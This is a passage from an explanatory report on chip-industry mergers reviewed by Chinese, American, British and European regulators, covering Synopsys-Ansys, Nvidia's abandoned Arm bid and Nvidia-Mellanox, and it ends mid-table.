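American agencies had cleared the deal twice, but no American law could make China rule on it. The U.S. government could only bargain, and by December the merger contract had already ended.

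### Applied Materials and Kokusai, Intel and Tower

Two more purchases ended the same way. In 2019 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip production machines, agreed to buy Kokusai Electric, a Japanese competitor, from the investment firm KKR. The original price was $2.2 billion, according to Electronics B2B, and it rose to $3.5 billion during the wait.

The contract expired on 19 March 2021. Three days later Applied Materials (2021), in *Applied's Board of Directors Supplements Stock Buyback Program*, told investors that the agreement "may have terminated" because the parties had been "unable to confirm timely regulatory approval in China". It allowed until 26 March for confirmation. On 29 March Applied Materials (2021) confirmed that the agreement had ended and that it would pay KKR $154 million. In 2015 the company had given up a bigger deal, a $10 billion merger with Tokyo Electron,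 but that time it knew that the US Justice Department had objected and why.

Intel agreed on 15 February 2022 to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli contract manufacturer, for $5.4 billion. Intel wanted to make chips for other companies, and Tower already had the customers and the experience. In October 2022, while regulators were reviewing the deal, the American government restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The deal's deadline, 15 August 2023, passed without Chinese approval. Intel (2023) said only that it could not obtain the required approvals "in a timely manner", and it paid Tower a $353 million termination fee. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) named China as the government that had not approved the deal.

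Tower said it had received "no indications regarding certain required regulatory approval", according to Windows Central's *Intel's purchase of Tower terminated, likely blocked by Chinese regulator*, even though Intel's chief executive had travelled to China in the preceding weeks to ask for approval. Investors had mostly given up on the deal by then. Tower's shares closed at $33.78 on the last day, 36% below Intel's offer of $53, as SiliconANGLE's *Intel scraps its $5.4B acquisition of Tower Semiconductor* (2023) reported.

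| Deal | Price | Agreed | Result | Break fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm and NXP | $44 billion | October 2016 | Lapsed 25 July 2018 | $2 billion |
| Applied Materials and Kokusai | $3.5 billion | 2019 | Lapsed 19 March 2021 | $154 million |
| Intel and Tower | $5.4 billion | February 2022 | Lapsed 15 August 2023 | $353 million |
| Synopsys and Ansys | $35 billion | January 2024 | Closed 17 July 2025 | None |

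### Synopsys and Ansys, called in by China

Synopsys, an American company, is one of the three main suppliers of chip-design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA). Ansys, also American, makes simulation software that predicts how a product will handle heat, stress, light or electrical power before it is built. They announced their merger on 16 January 2024, and their turnover in China was too low to require a filing there.

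SAMR reviewed the deal anyway, telling Synopsys on 14 May 2024 to file under its power to call in deals below the thresholds. O'Melveny's *China's SAMR Tests Its 'Call In' Power in Synopsys/Ansys* (2024) describes this as the first published use of that power against a merger between two foreign companies. The O'Melveny lawyers assume that SAMR needs little evidence of harm to use it. SAMR had reportedly met Chinese competitors, customers and industry associations, who urged it to step in. They complained that Synopsys would bundle the two companies' products or make them work badly with rival software. They also worried about American export controls, which did cut them off about a year later. O'Melveny says Chinese stakeholders often raise this concern when an American chip company makes an acquisition.

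On 28 May 2025 the FTC (2025) announced that it would allow the merger if the companies sold off certain products. The next day the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Synopsys a letter imposing new export restrictions on China. The bureau can require a particular company to get a licence by writing to it, without first publishing a rule. Cadence and Siemens, the other big EDA suppliers, faced the same requirement, according to TrendForce.

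In a message to its Chinese staff quoted by the Taipei Times (2025), Synopsys said it understood the letter to "broadly prohibit the sales of our products and services in China". It blocked deliveries and stopped taking orders there. Synopsys (2025) also withdrew its financial forecasts. Caixin Global's *China Approves Synopsys–Ansys Merger With Eight Conditions Amid Post-Sanctions Rebound* (2025) reports that the measures froze licence renewals and blocked software updates. Chip designers depend on current versions of these tools. Synopsys (2025) announced that the bureau withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, effective immediately.

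| Date | American government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | | SAMR tells Synopsys to file |
| Early December 2024 | | SAMR accepts the filing and its 180-day limit begins |
| 28 May 2025 | FTC allows the merger if the companies sell certain products | |
| 29 May 2025 | Commerce Department restricts sales of chip-design software to China | |
| June 2025 | In London talks, officials signal that they will lift some restrictions | In London talks, officials promise to review technology exports lawfully; SAMR postpones its approval |
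| 2 July 2025 | Commerce Department withdraws the software restrictions | |
| 14 July 2025 | | SAMR approves the merger with eight conditions |

The Synopsys-Ansys merger closed three days after SAMR's approval. The contract set a 15 July deadline for closing, which the companies could extend to January 2026, according to DealStreetAsia's *China gives conditional nod to Synopsys-Ansys deal, removing last major hurdle*.

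SAMR published seven of its eight conditions and withheld the other one completely. Slaughter and May's *SAMR Issues Three Conditional Clearances after Year-long Hiatus* lists them. Two are structural remedies:

- Synopsys must sell its entire optical and photonic simulation business, whose software models how devices handle light.
- Ansys must sell its power analysis software business.

The other five are promises about conduct that last at least ten years:

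- honour all existing customer contracts, and supply EDA products to Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms;
- never tie or bundle the two companies' relevant products;
- keep supporting the industry-standard file formats that the EDA products already support;
- maintain existing agreements that let the products work with other companies' software, and renew them on request;
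- sign such agreements with other EDA suppliers.

According to Huld's *SAMR's Extraterritorial M&A Review*, the sales match what the European and British authorities and the FTC required. Keysight, an American maker of test equipment, agreed to buy both businesses, and Synopsys had every approval for that sale by 10 October (Synopsys, 2025). Only China required the supply promises, and Synopsys can't fully guarantee them. If the Commerce Department sends another letter, the company would have to break either American export law or its promises to SAMR. Nvidia ran into a similar conflict over the promises it made in China when it bought Mellanox.

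### Trade leverage and its rivals as explanations

Foreign businesspeople often suspect that China delays American mergers to gain an advantage in trade disputes. Foster and Zhu (2025), in *China Is Clearing More Global Deals*, give some support to this. They note that SAMR approved two large American deals, Synopsys's and the agricultural trader Bunge's purchase of its rival Viterra, within days of a trade thaw in the summer of 2025. They think this follows a pattern from Trump's first term, when approvals tended to come after meetings between ministers.

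The dates in Bunge's case closely follow the US-China talks. SAMR had paused its review for more than 11 months, according to Slaughter and May. It resumed the review on 6 June 2025, the day after Trump and Xi spoke by telephone, and approved the deal on 12 June, two days after the London talks ended. But in the same weeks SAMR also resumed its review of the Japanese airline group ANA's purchase of Nippon Cargo Airlines, after a 17-month pause, and cleared it. That deal involved no American company. An authority working through a backlog would have produced the same cluster of approvals.

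The timing in the Synopsys case has at least three possible explanations. SAMR may have held the merger back to get the software restrictions lifted. It may also have been unable to accept a promise to supply Chinese customers from a company that the US government had forbidden to supply them. Or it may have been working to the contract's deadline of 15 July. *China delays approval of $35bn US chip merger*, a Financial Times report reposted by Nenni, cites two sources who disagreed. One said that the American restrictions had complicated the approval, and the other blamed the complexity of the deal itself, though both could be right.

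The United States was also using its restrictions as leverage. According to the same report, a senior White House official said in June that Trump might ease technology controls if China sped up shipments of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. That makes it harder to treat the US licensing decision as a security measure and China's merger review as politics.

Ordinary competition concerns explain a good part of what SAMR asked for. Synopsys and Ansys had a combined share of up to 70–75% in some of the markets it examined, and a merger at that level would draw objections almost anywhere. According to Yin, about 42% of chip deals went through SAMR's slower normal procedure in 2021, against 19% to 25% of deals in the digital, chemical and pharmaceutical sectors. That fits the competition explanation, because the fast track is mainly for companies with small market shares. But SAMR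 decides who gets the fast track, so extra suspicion of a sensitive industry could produce the same figures. *A Reflection on China's Merger Reviews*, an economists' analysis, finds that Chinese reviews as a whole have become significantly faster over the years.

Review times are recorded only for deals that received a decision, so they leave out the ones that matter most here, which China let expire without one, as with Qualcomm's bid for NXP. They can't be used to measure how often this happened. The low rate of intervention that Monaghan, Ren and Wang (2025) cite in *China Merger Control* to defend the system has the same limit. They count 61 conditional approvals and three prohibitions among 5,781 cases from 2008 to 2023, about 1.1%, and acknowledge that some companies gave up before an expected refusal.

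Wolters Kluwer's *The 2025 Comeback of Chinese Merger Control Enforcement* finds that around 80% of conditional approvals and prohibitions since 2008 concerned foreign companies, even though mergers between Chinese companies had come to outnumber those involving foreigners by 2020. The raw percentage isn't a fair comparison, because big cross-border mergers are the most likely to combine large market shares. A fair comparison would match foreign and Chinese deals by share.

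Older evidence points more firmly to politics. For *Merger Control under China's Anti-Monopoly Law*, Sokol (2013) surveyed competition lawyers in 2012 and got answers from 87 of the 98 firms he approached. Unlike a count of decisions, the survey covered mergers that companies had considered and dropped. He concluded that political factors "may be used extensively" in China's system. But the respondents all worked for firms outside China and had clients with reason to complain, and the survey was done six years before SAMR was created.

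Slow procedure probably explains more of the delay in China's merger reviews than suspicions of deliberate stalling suggest. SAMR had about 20 merger staff against the European Commission's 117, according to Monaghan, Ren and Wang, yet it handled 797 cases in 2023, more than twice the Commission's number. That is about 40 cases a person against three, though the real gap is smaller because five local offices now handle over 80% of China's simple cases. Cases still have to wait before the review starts, and Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* notes that no legal time limit applies to the stage before SAMR accepts a filing. In six conditional reviews from around 2021, Monaghan, Shan and Wang found that this stage took 74 days on average. Five of the six companies then had to withdraw and refile once, and Cisco, which was buying the optical networking company Acacia, had to do so twice.

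The length of SAMR's review of the Synopsys merger depends on where the count begins. Synopsys waited 14 months from the day SAMR called the deal in. Slaughter and May count 12 months from the filing. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* counts 221 days from acceptance, compared with 631 for ANA and 503 for Bunge. The only deal cleared with conditions in 2024, between two Japanese companies, took 475 days. Synopsys was the quickest of the four, but if China were slowing American deals in particular, a chip merger between two American companies during a trade war should have been among the slowest. A heavy workload is still a poor excuse for the wait, because SAMR chose to review the merger when it had no duty to.

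Concern about American export controls may explain China's handling of some of these deals better than trade leverage does. NXP was Dutch and Tower Israeli, and each sale to an American owner would have left Chinese customers with one fewer supplier that those controls could not easily reach. Ansys was already American, so its sale to Synopsys changed much less. Kokusai fits less well because the Japanese company already belonged to KKR, an American investment firm, and the sale would have moved it from one American owner to another. Mellanox, an Israeli company, does not fit at all, since China let Nvidia buy it in 2020 in return for supply promises. Four or five deals are also too few to prove a rule. But the concern would be sincere, would not depend on a trade war, and matches what Chinese companies reportedly told SAMR about Synopsys.

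SAMR also follows instructions that have little to do with the United States. According to Emch's *2025: The Year Chinese Merger Control Came Back!* (2025), merger enforcement eased after the pandemic, when the Chinese leadership told officials to be pragmatic and friendly to business. It tightened again in 2025. Skadden's *China Merger Control Process Should Remain Navigable Even if Tensions Rise* (2025) describes how SAMR consults powerful government agencies, industry associations and the merging companies' Chinese competitors during a review. A delay may therefore come from one ministry that has not yet agreed, rather than from a decision to retaliate.

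Trade politics probably decided the fate of the NXP deal, but the evidence is circumstantial. For Synopsys, competition concerns explain the divestitures SAMR demanded, and supply security explains the promises. Trade politics is a plausible but unproven reason for the last six weeks of delay. Kokusai and Tower are harder to judge because their contracts expired without a published Chinese decision, and no leader later offered to revive them.

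### What companies changed

Buyers have started to allow for the wait in their contracts. Intel gave itself 18 months to complete the Tower deal, and Synopsys's contract allowed up to two years. Huld advises companies to allow at least six months beyond the legal limit, and to consider filing voluntarily when a deal falls below the thresholds but might draw attention. Keysight filed voluntarily when it bought Spirent, a British maker of network-testing equipment, and SAMR accepted the filing in less than four months. In the Synopsys case, acceptance took almost seven months from the day SAMR demanded a filing.

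Longer contracts reduce the risk that a deal will expire during a review, but they also give reviewers more time and do not reduce the cost of waiting. The price for Kokusai rose by more than half before that deal failed.

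## Nvidia's bid for Arm, abandoned in 2022 under pressure from several regulators

When Nvidia tried to buy the British chip designer Arm, British, European and American authorities each published their objections, whereas China never publicly explained why it had not approved the Applied Materials and Intel deals. None of the three authorities accepted the promises Nvidia offered in response. Nvidia gave up in February 2022, 17 months after signing and before any of the three had reached a final decision, so no court or agency ever ruled on whether the objections were right.

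### What Arm sells

At the time, Arm designed processors and licensed the designs to other companies, but sold no chips itself. It specialises in central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a device's software. Every CPU follows a fixed list of basic instructions, called its instruction set architecture. Switching architectures is slow and expensive because programs for one need reworking before they run on another. Arm owns one of the two main architectures. Intel and AMD control the other, x86, and mostly keep it for their own chips.

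Arm sells two kinds of licence, according to *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021), the formal reply by NVIDIA, SoftBank and Arm to the FTC. An implementation licence gives the customer a finished CPU design to build into its own chip, while an architectural licence lets it design its own CPU around Arm's instruction set. Arm collects licence fees and royalties.

The FTC said in its complaint that Arm had more than a thousand licensees and that nearly every smartphone contained its technology (Scupp, 2021, *FTC Seeks to Maintain the Neutrality of the "Switzerland" of the Computing Industry*). People in the industry called Arm their Switzerland because it didn't compete with its customers. Nvidia used Arm's designs in chips for cars, game consoles and data centre networking, and so did many of its competitors.

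Some of those rivals, such as makers of SmartNICs, had no ready substitute for Arm's designs. A SmartNIC is a network card with its own processors, which take over jobs such as security and storage traffic from a server's main CPU. Nvidia had entered this business in 2020 by buying Mellanox. Arm's share of the CPU designs in SmartNICs had been close to 100% for years, according to the CMA's *NVIDIA – Arm* (2021), the British authority's first-stage report. Alternatives existed, including RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use free of charge, but many licensees told the CMA that they did not expect a credible substitute for Arm within five years.

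### The terms of September 2020

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that owned Arm, was the seller. Its *(Correction) Sale of All Shares in Subsidiary Arm Limited* (2020) put the price at up to $40 billion. Arm announced that Nvidia would pay $12 billion in cash, including $2 billion at signing, and 44.3 million of its own shares, then worth $21.5 billion. SoftBank could earn up to $5 billion more if Arm performed well, and Arm's staff would receive $1.5 billion in Nvidia shares.

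Because the number of shares was fixed, the deal's value rose with Nvidia's share price. By December 2021 it was worth about $80 billion, according to Reuters' *U.S. says Nvidia-Arm deal harms market for networking, self-driving car chips*. The rising value gave SoftBank more reason to wait for the regulators.

### The reviews, from January 2021 to February 2022

The British review started first. The CMA asked for comments on 6 January 2021, according to its case record, *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry*. Qualcomm, whose own purchase of NXP had failed three years earlier, was soon lobbying American, European, British and Chinese regulators against the deal. It argued that Nvidia could make the purchase profitable only by restricting Arm's technology, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Federal Trade Commission Sues to Block Nvidia's Planned Arm Acquisition* (2021).

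On 19 April Oliver Dowden, then the British minister responsible for digital policy, intervened on national security grounds, so the CMA advised his department during the first stage. The CMA delivered its report on 20 July. The law set no deadline for ministers to act on it, and they took almost four months. On 16 November the new minister, Nadine Dorries, ordered an in-depth inquiry on both competition and security grounds. The CMA had until 2 May 2022 to finish it.

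Nvidia did not notify the European Commission of the deal until 8 September 2021, almost a year after signing. It had warned in August that approvals were taking longer than expected, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens in-depth investigation into Nvidia takeover of Arm on competition concerns* (2021). On 6 October Nvidia offered commitments, but the Commission thought them too weak to test with Nvidia's customers and rivals. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 27 October, with a deadline of 15 March 2022.

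The US FTC sued to block the deal on 2 December 2021 (FTC, 2021). Its commissioners voted 4-0 to bring the case before the agency's own administrative judge, with a trial due to start on 9 August 2022. China, Japan and South Korea were still reviewing the deal when the FTC sued, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. China's regulator, SAMR, never published a decision or an objection.

*Nvidia to withdraw from acquisition of SoftBank's Arm* (King, 2022) reported on 7 February 2022 that Nvidia was abandoning the deal, and the companies confirmed it the next day. SoftBank kept the $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance, Nvidia kept a 20-year licence to Arm's technology, and Arm began preparing to go public (NVIDIA and SoftBank Group, 2022). The CMA cancelled its inquiry on 8 February, and the FTC dismissed its complaint.

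### How Nvidia could have used Arm against its rivals

The authorities argued that the merger could foreclose rivals that depended on Arm. It would not have removed a competitor from any market, because Nvidia and Arm did not compete with each other. To make a foreclosure case, an authority has to show that the merged company could harm its rivals and would profit from doing so.

The FTC said Nvidia could have used Arm to disadvantage rivals by raising Arm's prices, delaying their access to new designs, cutting back their technical support, or steering Arm's development towards features that suited Nvidia. The CMA distinguished total foreclosure, a refusal to supply, from partial foreclosure, meaning higher prices or worse quality. Partial foreclosure is harder to detect, because a rival that gets a design six months late may not know that Nvidia had it earlier.

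The CMA also saw a danger in the way data centre products work together. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A GPU has to exchange data with a CPU and a network card, and a merged company could have made Nvidia's GPUs work best with its own CPUs and SmartNICs. Customers would then have bought the whole set from Nvidia, even if a rival's CPU was better.

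The CMA's argument that Nvidia could have profited by withholding Arm's designs from rivals is easiest to follow for game consoles. Nvidia supplies the main chip for Nintendo's Switch. If it had owned Arm and denied Arm's designs to a newcomer bidding to supply the next console's chip, it would have lost none of Arm's current console royalties, only the future ones it would have earned if the newcomer had won. By keeping the contract, Nvidia would have earned much more from selling the chip for the life of the console.

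The CMA kept the actual royalties and prices confidential, but a hypothetical example shows how Nvidia could gain by weakening a rival. Suppose a rival's networking chip sells for $1,000 and Arm collects a $20 royalty on it, while Nvidia makes a $400 profit on its competing chip. If Nvidia gives the rival a worse design and the rival loses 100 sales, Arm loses $2,000 in royalties. Nvidia makes up the loss if five of those 100 customers buy its chip instead, and it profits from every one after that. Because royalties are small next to chip profits, even a modest shift in sales makes this kind of foreclosure worthwhile.

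This sum leaves out the risk that other licensees, including the phone chip makers that bring in most of Arm's revenue, would see what had happened and leave. The companies argued that such a loss of trust would defeat the purpose of the purchase. The CMA answered that licensees could not leave quickly, since they lacked good alternatives and would have to rework their software. That is persuasive over five years but less so over fifteen, because a hostile Arm would have given the whole industry a reason to invest in RISC-V.

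The FTC was also concerned that Nvidia could learn its competitors' secrets through Arm. Licensees routinely tell Arm about products still in development because Arm helps to design, test and fix them. Even if Nvidia never looked at that information, licensees might have told Arm less, which would have harmed both their products and Arm's designs. The companies replied that the FTC had overstated how much licensees share. The FTC also expected Arm to drop innovations that might hurt Nvidia's sales. Nobody could have measured that loss, because the products would never have existed.

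The authorities broadly agreed on where the harm would fall, though the FTC kept its case narrower.

| Market for chips used in | FTC | CMA | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre CPUs | Yes (Arm-based, for cloud companies) | Yes | Yes |
| SmartNICs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data centre GPUs | No | Yes | No |
| Driver assistance in cars | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information and entertainment in cars | No | Yes | Yes |
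| High-performance connected devices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Game consoles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Personal computers | No | Not settled | Yes |

The FTC had to prepare for a trial, so it had reason to focus on a few markets where its evidence was strong. Its public complaint did not give Nvidia's share of any of them (Skadden, *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm*, 2021). The CMA was only deciding whether an in-depth inquiry was justified, so it could list every market with a plausible problem and leave further analysis for later.

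### What Nvidia promised and why the agencies refused

Nvidia made its first detailed offer to the CMA on 28 June 2021. For five years, it would keep Arm's licensing open on current terms, give every licensee the same access to Arm's technology that Nvidia had, and put no restrictions on how Arm-based chips worked with other companies' products. Confidentiality agreements would protect customers' secrets, and an outside monitoring trustee with access to a database of Arm's contracts would check compliance.

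Five years fell "manifestly short" of what was needed, the CMA replied, because chip development cycles are long. But it would have refused a longer version too, and its reasons apply to many promises about conduct:

- Rivals could not have seen one another's contracts, so they could not have told whether Nvidia was offering them fair terms.
- Nvidia could have met a promise of technical support while assigning its best engineers to its own products.
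- Through everyday contact with Arm's engineers, Nvidia could have influenced what they developed next and learned of new designs before customers did.
- Arm staff who had worked on a competitor's product could have moved to another part of the company and taken their knowledge along.
- The trustee would have depended on rivals to report breaches, and rivals would rarely have had the evidence.

The law let the minister accept promises from Nvidia instead of ordering an in-depth inquiry, but the minister had to follow the view of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on whether they would fix the harm to competition. The CMA doubted that anyone would notice if Nvidia broke its promises, which was partly an admission that its own capacity was limited. It also rejected the sale of part of Arm's design business, which nobody had proposed, because Arm might not survive being split.

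By December the companies were offering the FTC eight commitments, some of which they now described as structural. Nvidia would set up a separate Arm Licensing Company with the sole right to license Arm's CPU designs outside China, where a joint venture with Chinese investors already handled licensing. Firewalls would stop the new company from passing customers' secrets to Nvidia. The new company would have to license to everyone on non-discriminatory terms, and licensees would get new designs at substantially the same time as Nvidia's own engineers.

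A separate sales company with its own staff would have addressed much of the CMA's list. It would have been easier to monitor than a promise about conduct, and Nvidia would not have known what each rival was paying or planning. The proposal did less about the direction of research, because Nvidia would still have owned Arm and paid its engineers. If they had concentrated on features that Nvidia's products needed, every licensee would have received those features on equal terms, and a rival that needed something else could not have claimed a breach. The companies complained that the FTC had sued without even acknowledging the commitments.

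### The case for the merger

Nvidia's best argument was that it would gain from licensing Arm's designs to as many companies as possible, because its main product, the GPU, needs a CPU to run a server. In 2021 nearly all server CPUs came from Intel and AMD. If strong Arm-based CPUs forced those two companies to cut prices, customers would have more money left for Nvidia's GPUs. Economists recognise that a company benefits when a product used with its own becomes cheaper.

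The companies also argued that Arm could not break into data centres alone. They said its main market, phones, was saturated, and it earned a fraction of what Intel and AMD could spend on research. Qualcomm had given up on Arm-based server CPUs in 2018, and Broadcom and Marvell had abandoned or redirected similar projects. Nvidia promised billions of dollars in new investment and said it would license its own future CPU designs to competitors, which it had never done. Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell, all important Arm customers, publicly supported the purchase in June 2021, although the CMA noted that they had also mentioned a need for safeguards.

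The argument about complementary products is strong for server CPUs, but it does not apply to SmartNICs or car chips, where Nvidia competed directly with other Arm licensees. It became weaker for CPUs too in April 2021, when Nvidia announced Grace, its own Arm-based data centre CPU. From then on, every other company's Arm-based server CPU complemented Nvidia's GPUs but also competed with Grace.

The CMA thought that the $40 billion price was hard to reconcile with the claim that Arm could not grow on its own. That objection is weak, since a buyer may pay extra for what it can do with a company. But the companies had not backed up their claim that the premium came from such gains, and the CMA found no evidence that Arm could get the investment only from Nvidia. It also gave little weight to Nvidia's statements that it would keep Arm open, because Nvidia had made them after announcing the deal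 or when it probably expected regulators to read them. Nvidia could hardly have produced better evidence of its intentions, so this part of the dispute needed a trial.

As the deal ended, the FTC and investors heard quite different accounts of Arm. In December 2021 the companies told the FTC that Arm faced "tremendous resource and technology challenges" on its own. In February 2022, when SoftBank began promoting a share sale, it and Arm forecast "both record revenues and record profits for this year", a phrase the FTC quoted in its closing statement. Both accounts could be true, because record income from phones would not necessarily pay for competing with Intel in servers.

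### How Britain added national security

Britain's separate investment screening law did not take effect until January 2022, so ministers reviewed the bid under the Enterprise Act 2002, which lets a minister intervene in a merger on a few public interest grounds, including national security. The minister issues a notice, and the CMA must then report by a set date. The minister must accept the CMA's conclusions about competition but decides the security question personally. The CMA explained in August 2021 that the minister could also return the case to it for an investigation on competition grounds alone. Dorries (2021) told Parliament that she had instead used her "quasi-judicial" powers to order an inquiry into both competition and national security.

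British law allowed the CMA to review the bid even though Arm sold mostly abroad. The CMA can normally review a merger only if the target is large in Britain, but for designers of computer processors and a few other sensitive businesses, £1 million of British turnover was enough in 2021. The lower threshold helped because Arm assigns its sales to the countries where its customers are, so most of its £1.5 billion turnover in 2020 counted as American or Asian.

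Of the six outside parties that sent the CMA their views on security, three worried about American control over Arm. Two of the three expected that an American owner would bring Arm's exports under American rules, so that the US rather than the UK would decide who could buy British designs. Others feared that a single company would control access to the processors in critical infrastructure and become an obvious target for attack. Another respondent warned that foreign regulators might demand rights over Arm's technology as a condition of their approval. This was plausible, since China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020 only after Nvidia promised to keep supplying Chinese customers.

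The CMA passed these views on without judging them. Nvidia responded by promising more research spending in Britain, a new design team, two AI centres and a supercomputer, all aimed at the ministry rather than at the competition problems. The CMA said five years was very short for these promises too. The minister received the government's own advice, including a report from the National Cyber Security Centre, but the case ended before the inquiry reached any conclusion on security.

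### Blocked or worn out

The FTC's lawsuit looks like the decisive step, although filing it did not legally block the merger. Normally the agency also asks a federal court for an injunction to keep the companies from merging before trial. Skadden explains that the FTC had no need to here, because the companies could not close without the European, British and Chinese approvals they were still waiting for. The FTC could therefore start its slower in-house procedure.

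Before December, Nvidia had a plausible route to approval. It could improve its commitments in Brussels and London during the in-depth reviews, get conditional approval in the spring of 2022, and settle with the FTC along the way. The lawsuit made a settlement much less likely, since all four commissioners had voted to sue after Nvidia had offered its remedies. The trial would begin almost two years after the deal was signed, and the same commissioners would then have heard any appeal from the judge's decision before Nvidia could reach an ordinary federal court. Even if Brussels and London had both approved the deal, it would have been delayed into 2023.

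Nvidia and Arm blamed "significant regulatory challenges" without naming a regulator. They withdrew five weeks before the European Commission's deadline, and Margrethe Vestager, its competition chief, had said in December 2021 that she was "deeply concerned" about the deal. The timing suggests that Commission officials may have told Nvidia privately to expect a prohibition. The FTC called the withdrawal the first time in many years that companies had abandoned a vertical merger, one between a supplier and its customer, during litigation.

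Delay alone probably did not end the deal. SoftBank stood to receive roughly twice the original price, and companies seldom give that up to save a few months if they expect to win. Unlike Qualcomm in China's review of its bid for NXP, Nvidia knew which markets worried the authorities and why its promises had failed to satisfy them, and it had a chance to respond. It gave up because it expected to lose in at least one jurisdiction, which would have been enough to stop the deal.

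But the authorities had met only the low standards of proof that apply at the start of a case. The CMA had found a "realistic prospect" of harm, the Commission had "serious doubts", and the FTC had "reason to believe" that the merger broke the law. Each would have needed stronger proof to prohibit the merger, and the FTC's legal position was uncertain. Scupp notes that Illumina's purchase of Grail, which went to trial earlier in 2021, was only the second vertical merger that an American enforcer had litigated in 40 years. That September, the FTC had voted 3-2 to withdraw its guidelines on such mergers. Skadden took the agency's unanimous vote against Nvidia as a sign that it would have challenged this deal with or without the guidelines.

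The FTC worked closely with its counterparts in the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and all three authorities that made their views public had objections. Their agreement made each one's task easier, because none had to oppose Nvidia alone or defend its objections in court.

### Arm and Nvidia since 2022

Arm listed its shares in New York in September 2023 at a value of about $54 billion, with SoftBank keeping roughly 90%. Nvidia was among the customers that bought shares in the offering. Arm's yearly research spending rose from around $1 billion to around $2 billion by March 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all now design Arm-based server CPUs for their own data centres. Nvidia has sold its Grace CPU alongside its AI processors since 2023, using the Arm licence it kept.

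Arm got into data centres without Nvidia as its owner, which counts against the companies' claim that only the merger could take it there. This evidence is not conclusive, because the AI boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 raised demand for every kind of data centre chip, and nobody in the 2021 reviews had planned for it. Nvidia's money might also have brought Arm there sooner or with better designs.

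Later events cannot show whether Nvidia would have used Arm to squeeze its rivals, because it never owned Arm. They do show that the danger would have grown. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company on the strength of its AI chips, which gave it more to gain from favouring its own CPUs and networking than it had in 2021. But stopping the merger did not keep the AI chip market open. Nvidia built its position without owning Arm, mostly on GPUs that do not need an Arm licence.

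The neutrality that the regulators were protecting has also weakened. In August 2022 Arm sued Qualcomm, one of its largest customers, over licences that Qualcomm had acquired with a start-up. A jury largely sided with Qualcomm in 2024. In March 2026 Arm announced its own data centre CPU, developed with Meta, which put it in competition with companies that license its designs. Arm now has a weaker form of the incentive for foreclosure that Nvidia would have had, because the more it earns from its own chips, the less a lost royalty matters.

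Merger control gave the authorities no say over Arm's licensing once Nvidia withdrew. If the British government had accepted the undertakings of June 2021 and the deal had closed in the spring of 2022, Nvidia would have had to keep Arm's licensing open until 2027, under a trustee's supervision. Under SoftBank, Arm has made no such promise to any regulator, and owes its customers only what their contracts and general competition law require.

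## Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, approved by China with conditions

In April 2020 SAMR, China's merger regulator, let Nvidia buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of network equipment, on seven conditions, five of which it published. The conditions still bind Nvidia in December 2026. China therefore kept a say over the purchase by allowing it, unlike the authorities that opposed the later Arm deal. SAMR has accused Nvidia of breaking the conditions, and members of Congress have questioned Nvidia's lawyer about a promise that SAMR never published.

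### What Mellanox's equipment does in an AI cluster

Training a large AI model on one chip would take far too long, so developers split the work among a cluster of thousands of GPUs in many servers. Each GPU processes its own portion of the data and calculates how the model should change. The GPUs must then combine their results before starting the next step, and a training run repeats this cycle many times. GPUs often sit idle while the results travel between them.

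If each step takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 of communication, the GPUs are calculating 80% of the time. On a slower network that needs 80 milliseconds for the same communication, each step takes 160 milliseconds instead of 100, and the operator would need at least 60% more GPUs to finish in the same time. A fast network can therefore make up for some missing computing power, which matters most to a buyer who can get only weaker chips and has to link more of them.

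Mellanox was best known for its adapters and switches for InfiniBand, a type of network that supercomputer builders favour because it moves data with very little delay. It also made fast adapters for Ethernet, the standard that most ordinary networks use. Nvidia already made GPUs, and buying Mellanox let it sell the networks that connect them. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia reported $8.2 billion of networking revenue, 162% more than a year earlier and more than it had paid for Mellanox. Part of that revenue came from NVLink, a connection between GPUs that Nvidia had developed itself before the purchase.

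### Thirteen months to an approval

Nvidia announced on 11 March 2019 that it would buy Mellanox for $125 a share, or $6.9 billion, according to AIwire's *NVIDIA Receives Approval to Proceed with Mellanox Acquisition from China's Antitrust Authority* (2020). The deal needed approval from SAMR, China's antitrust regulator, because of Mellanox's large sales in China, which were $372 million of its roughly $1.3 billion revenue in 2019, according to Globes' *To buy Mellanox, Nvidia made covert China deal* (2026). Investors remembered that Qualcomm's bid for NXP had expired less than eight months earlier while waiting for China's approval. In June 2019 Mellanox's shares closed at $110.79, so a buyer at that price would gain 12.8% if the deal went through. Globes' *Investors fear China's regulator could sink Nvidia-Mellanox deal* attributed the gap between the share price and Nvidia's offer to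 fear that SAMR might block the deal.

The law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) describes the review by SAMR, China's market regulator. The companies filed in April 2019, and SAMR took almost four months to accept the filing. They withdrew it on 9 February 2020, two days before SAMR's 180-day limit expired. SAMR accepted a new filing three days later, which restarted the 180 days. By then the European Commission had cleared the deal without conditions, and only SAMR's approval was outstanding. The companies submitted their final commitments on 10 April, and SAMR approved the deal on 16 April, eight weeks before the contract's 10 June deadline for completing it.

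Akin Gump thought the approval came sooner than many had expected. Its lawyers credited Nvidia with offering strong commitments early, and SAMR with speeding up important cases during the pandemic. Above all, they thought China wanted to look like a responsible country that welcomed globalisation. The United States and China had also signed a trade truce in January 2020, so the approval fits the pattern Foster and Zhu describe, in which China clears mergers after tensions ease.

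### What worried SAMR

Nvidia and Mellanox did not compete with each other, and neither was an essential supplier to the other's rivals in the way Arm was to Nvidia's. But customers bought both companies' products for the same data centres, and both had very large market shares.

| Product | Company | Share worldwide | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
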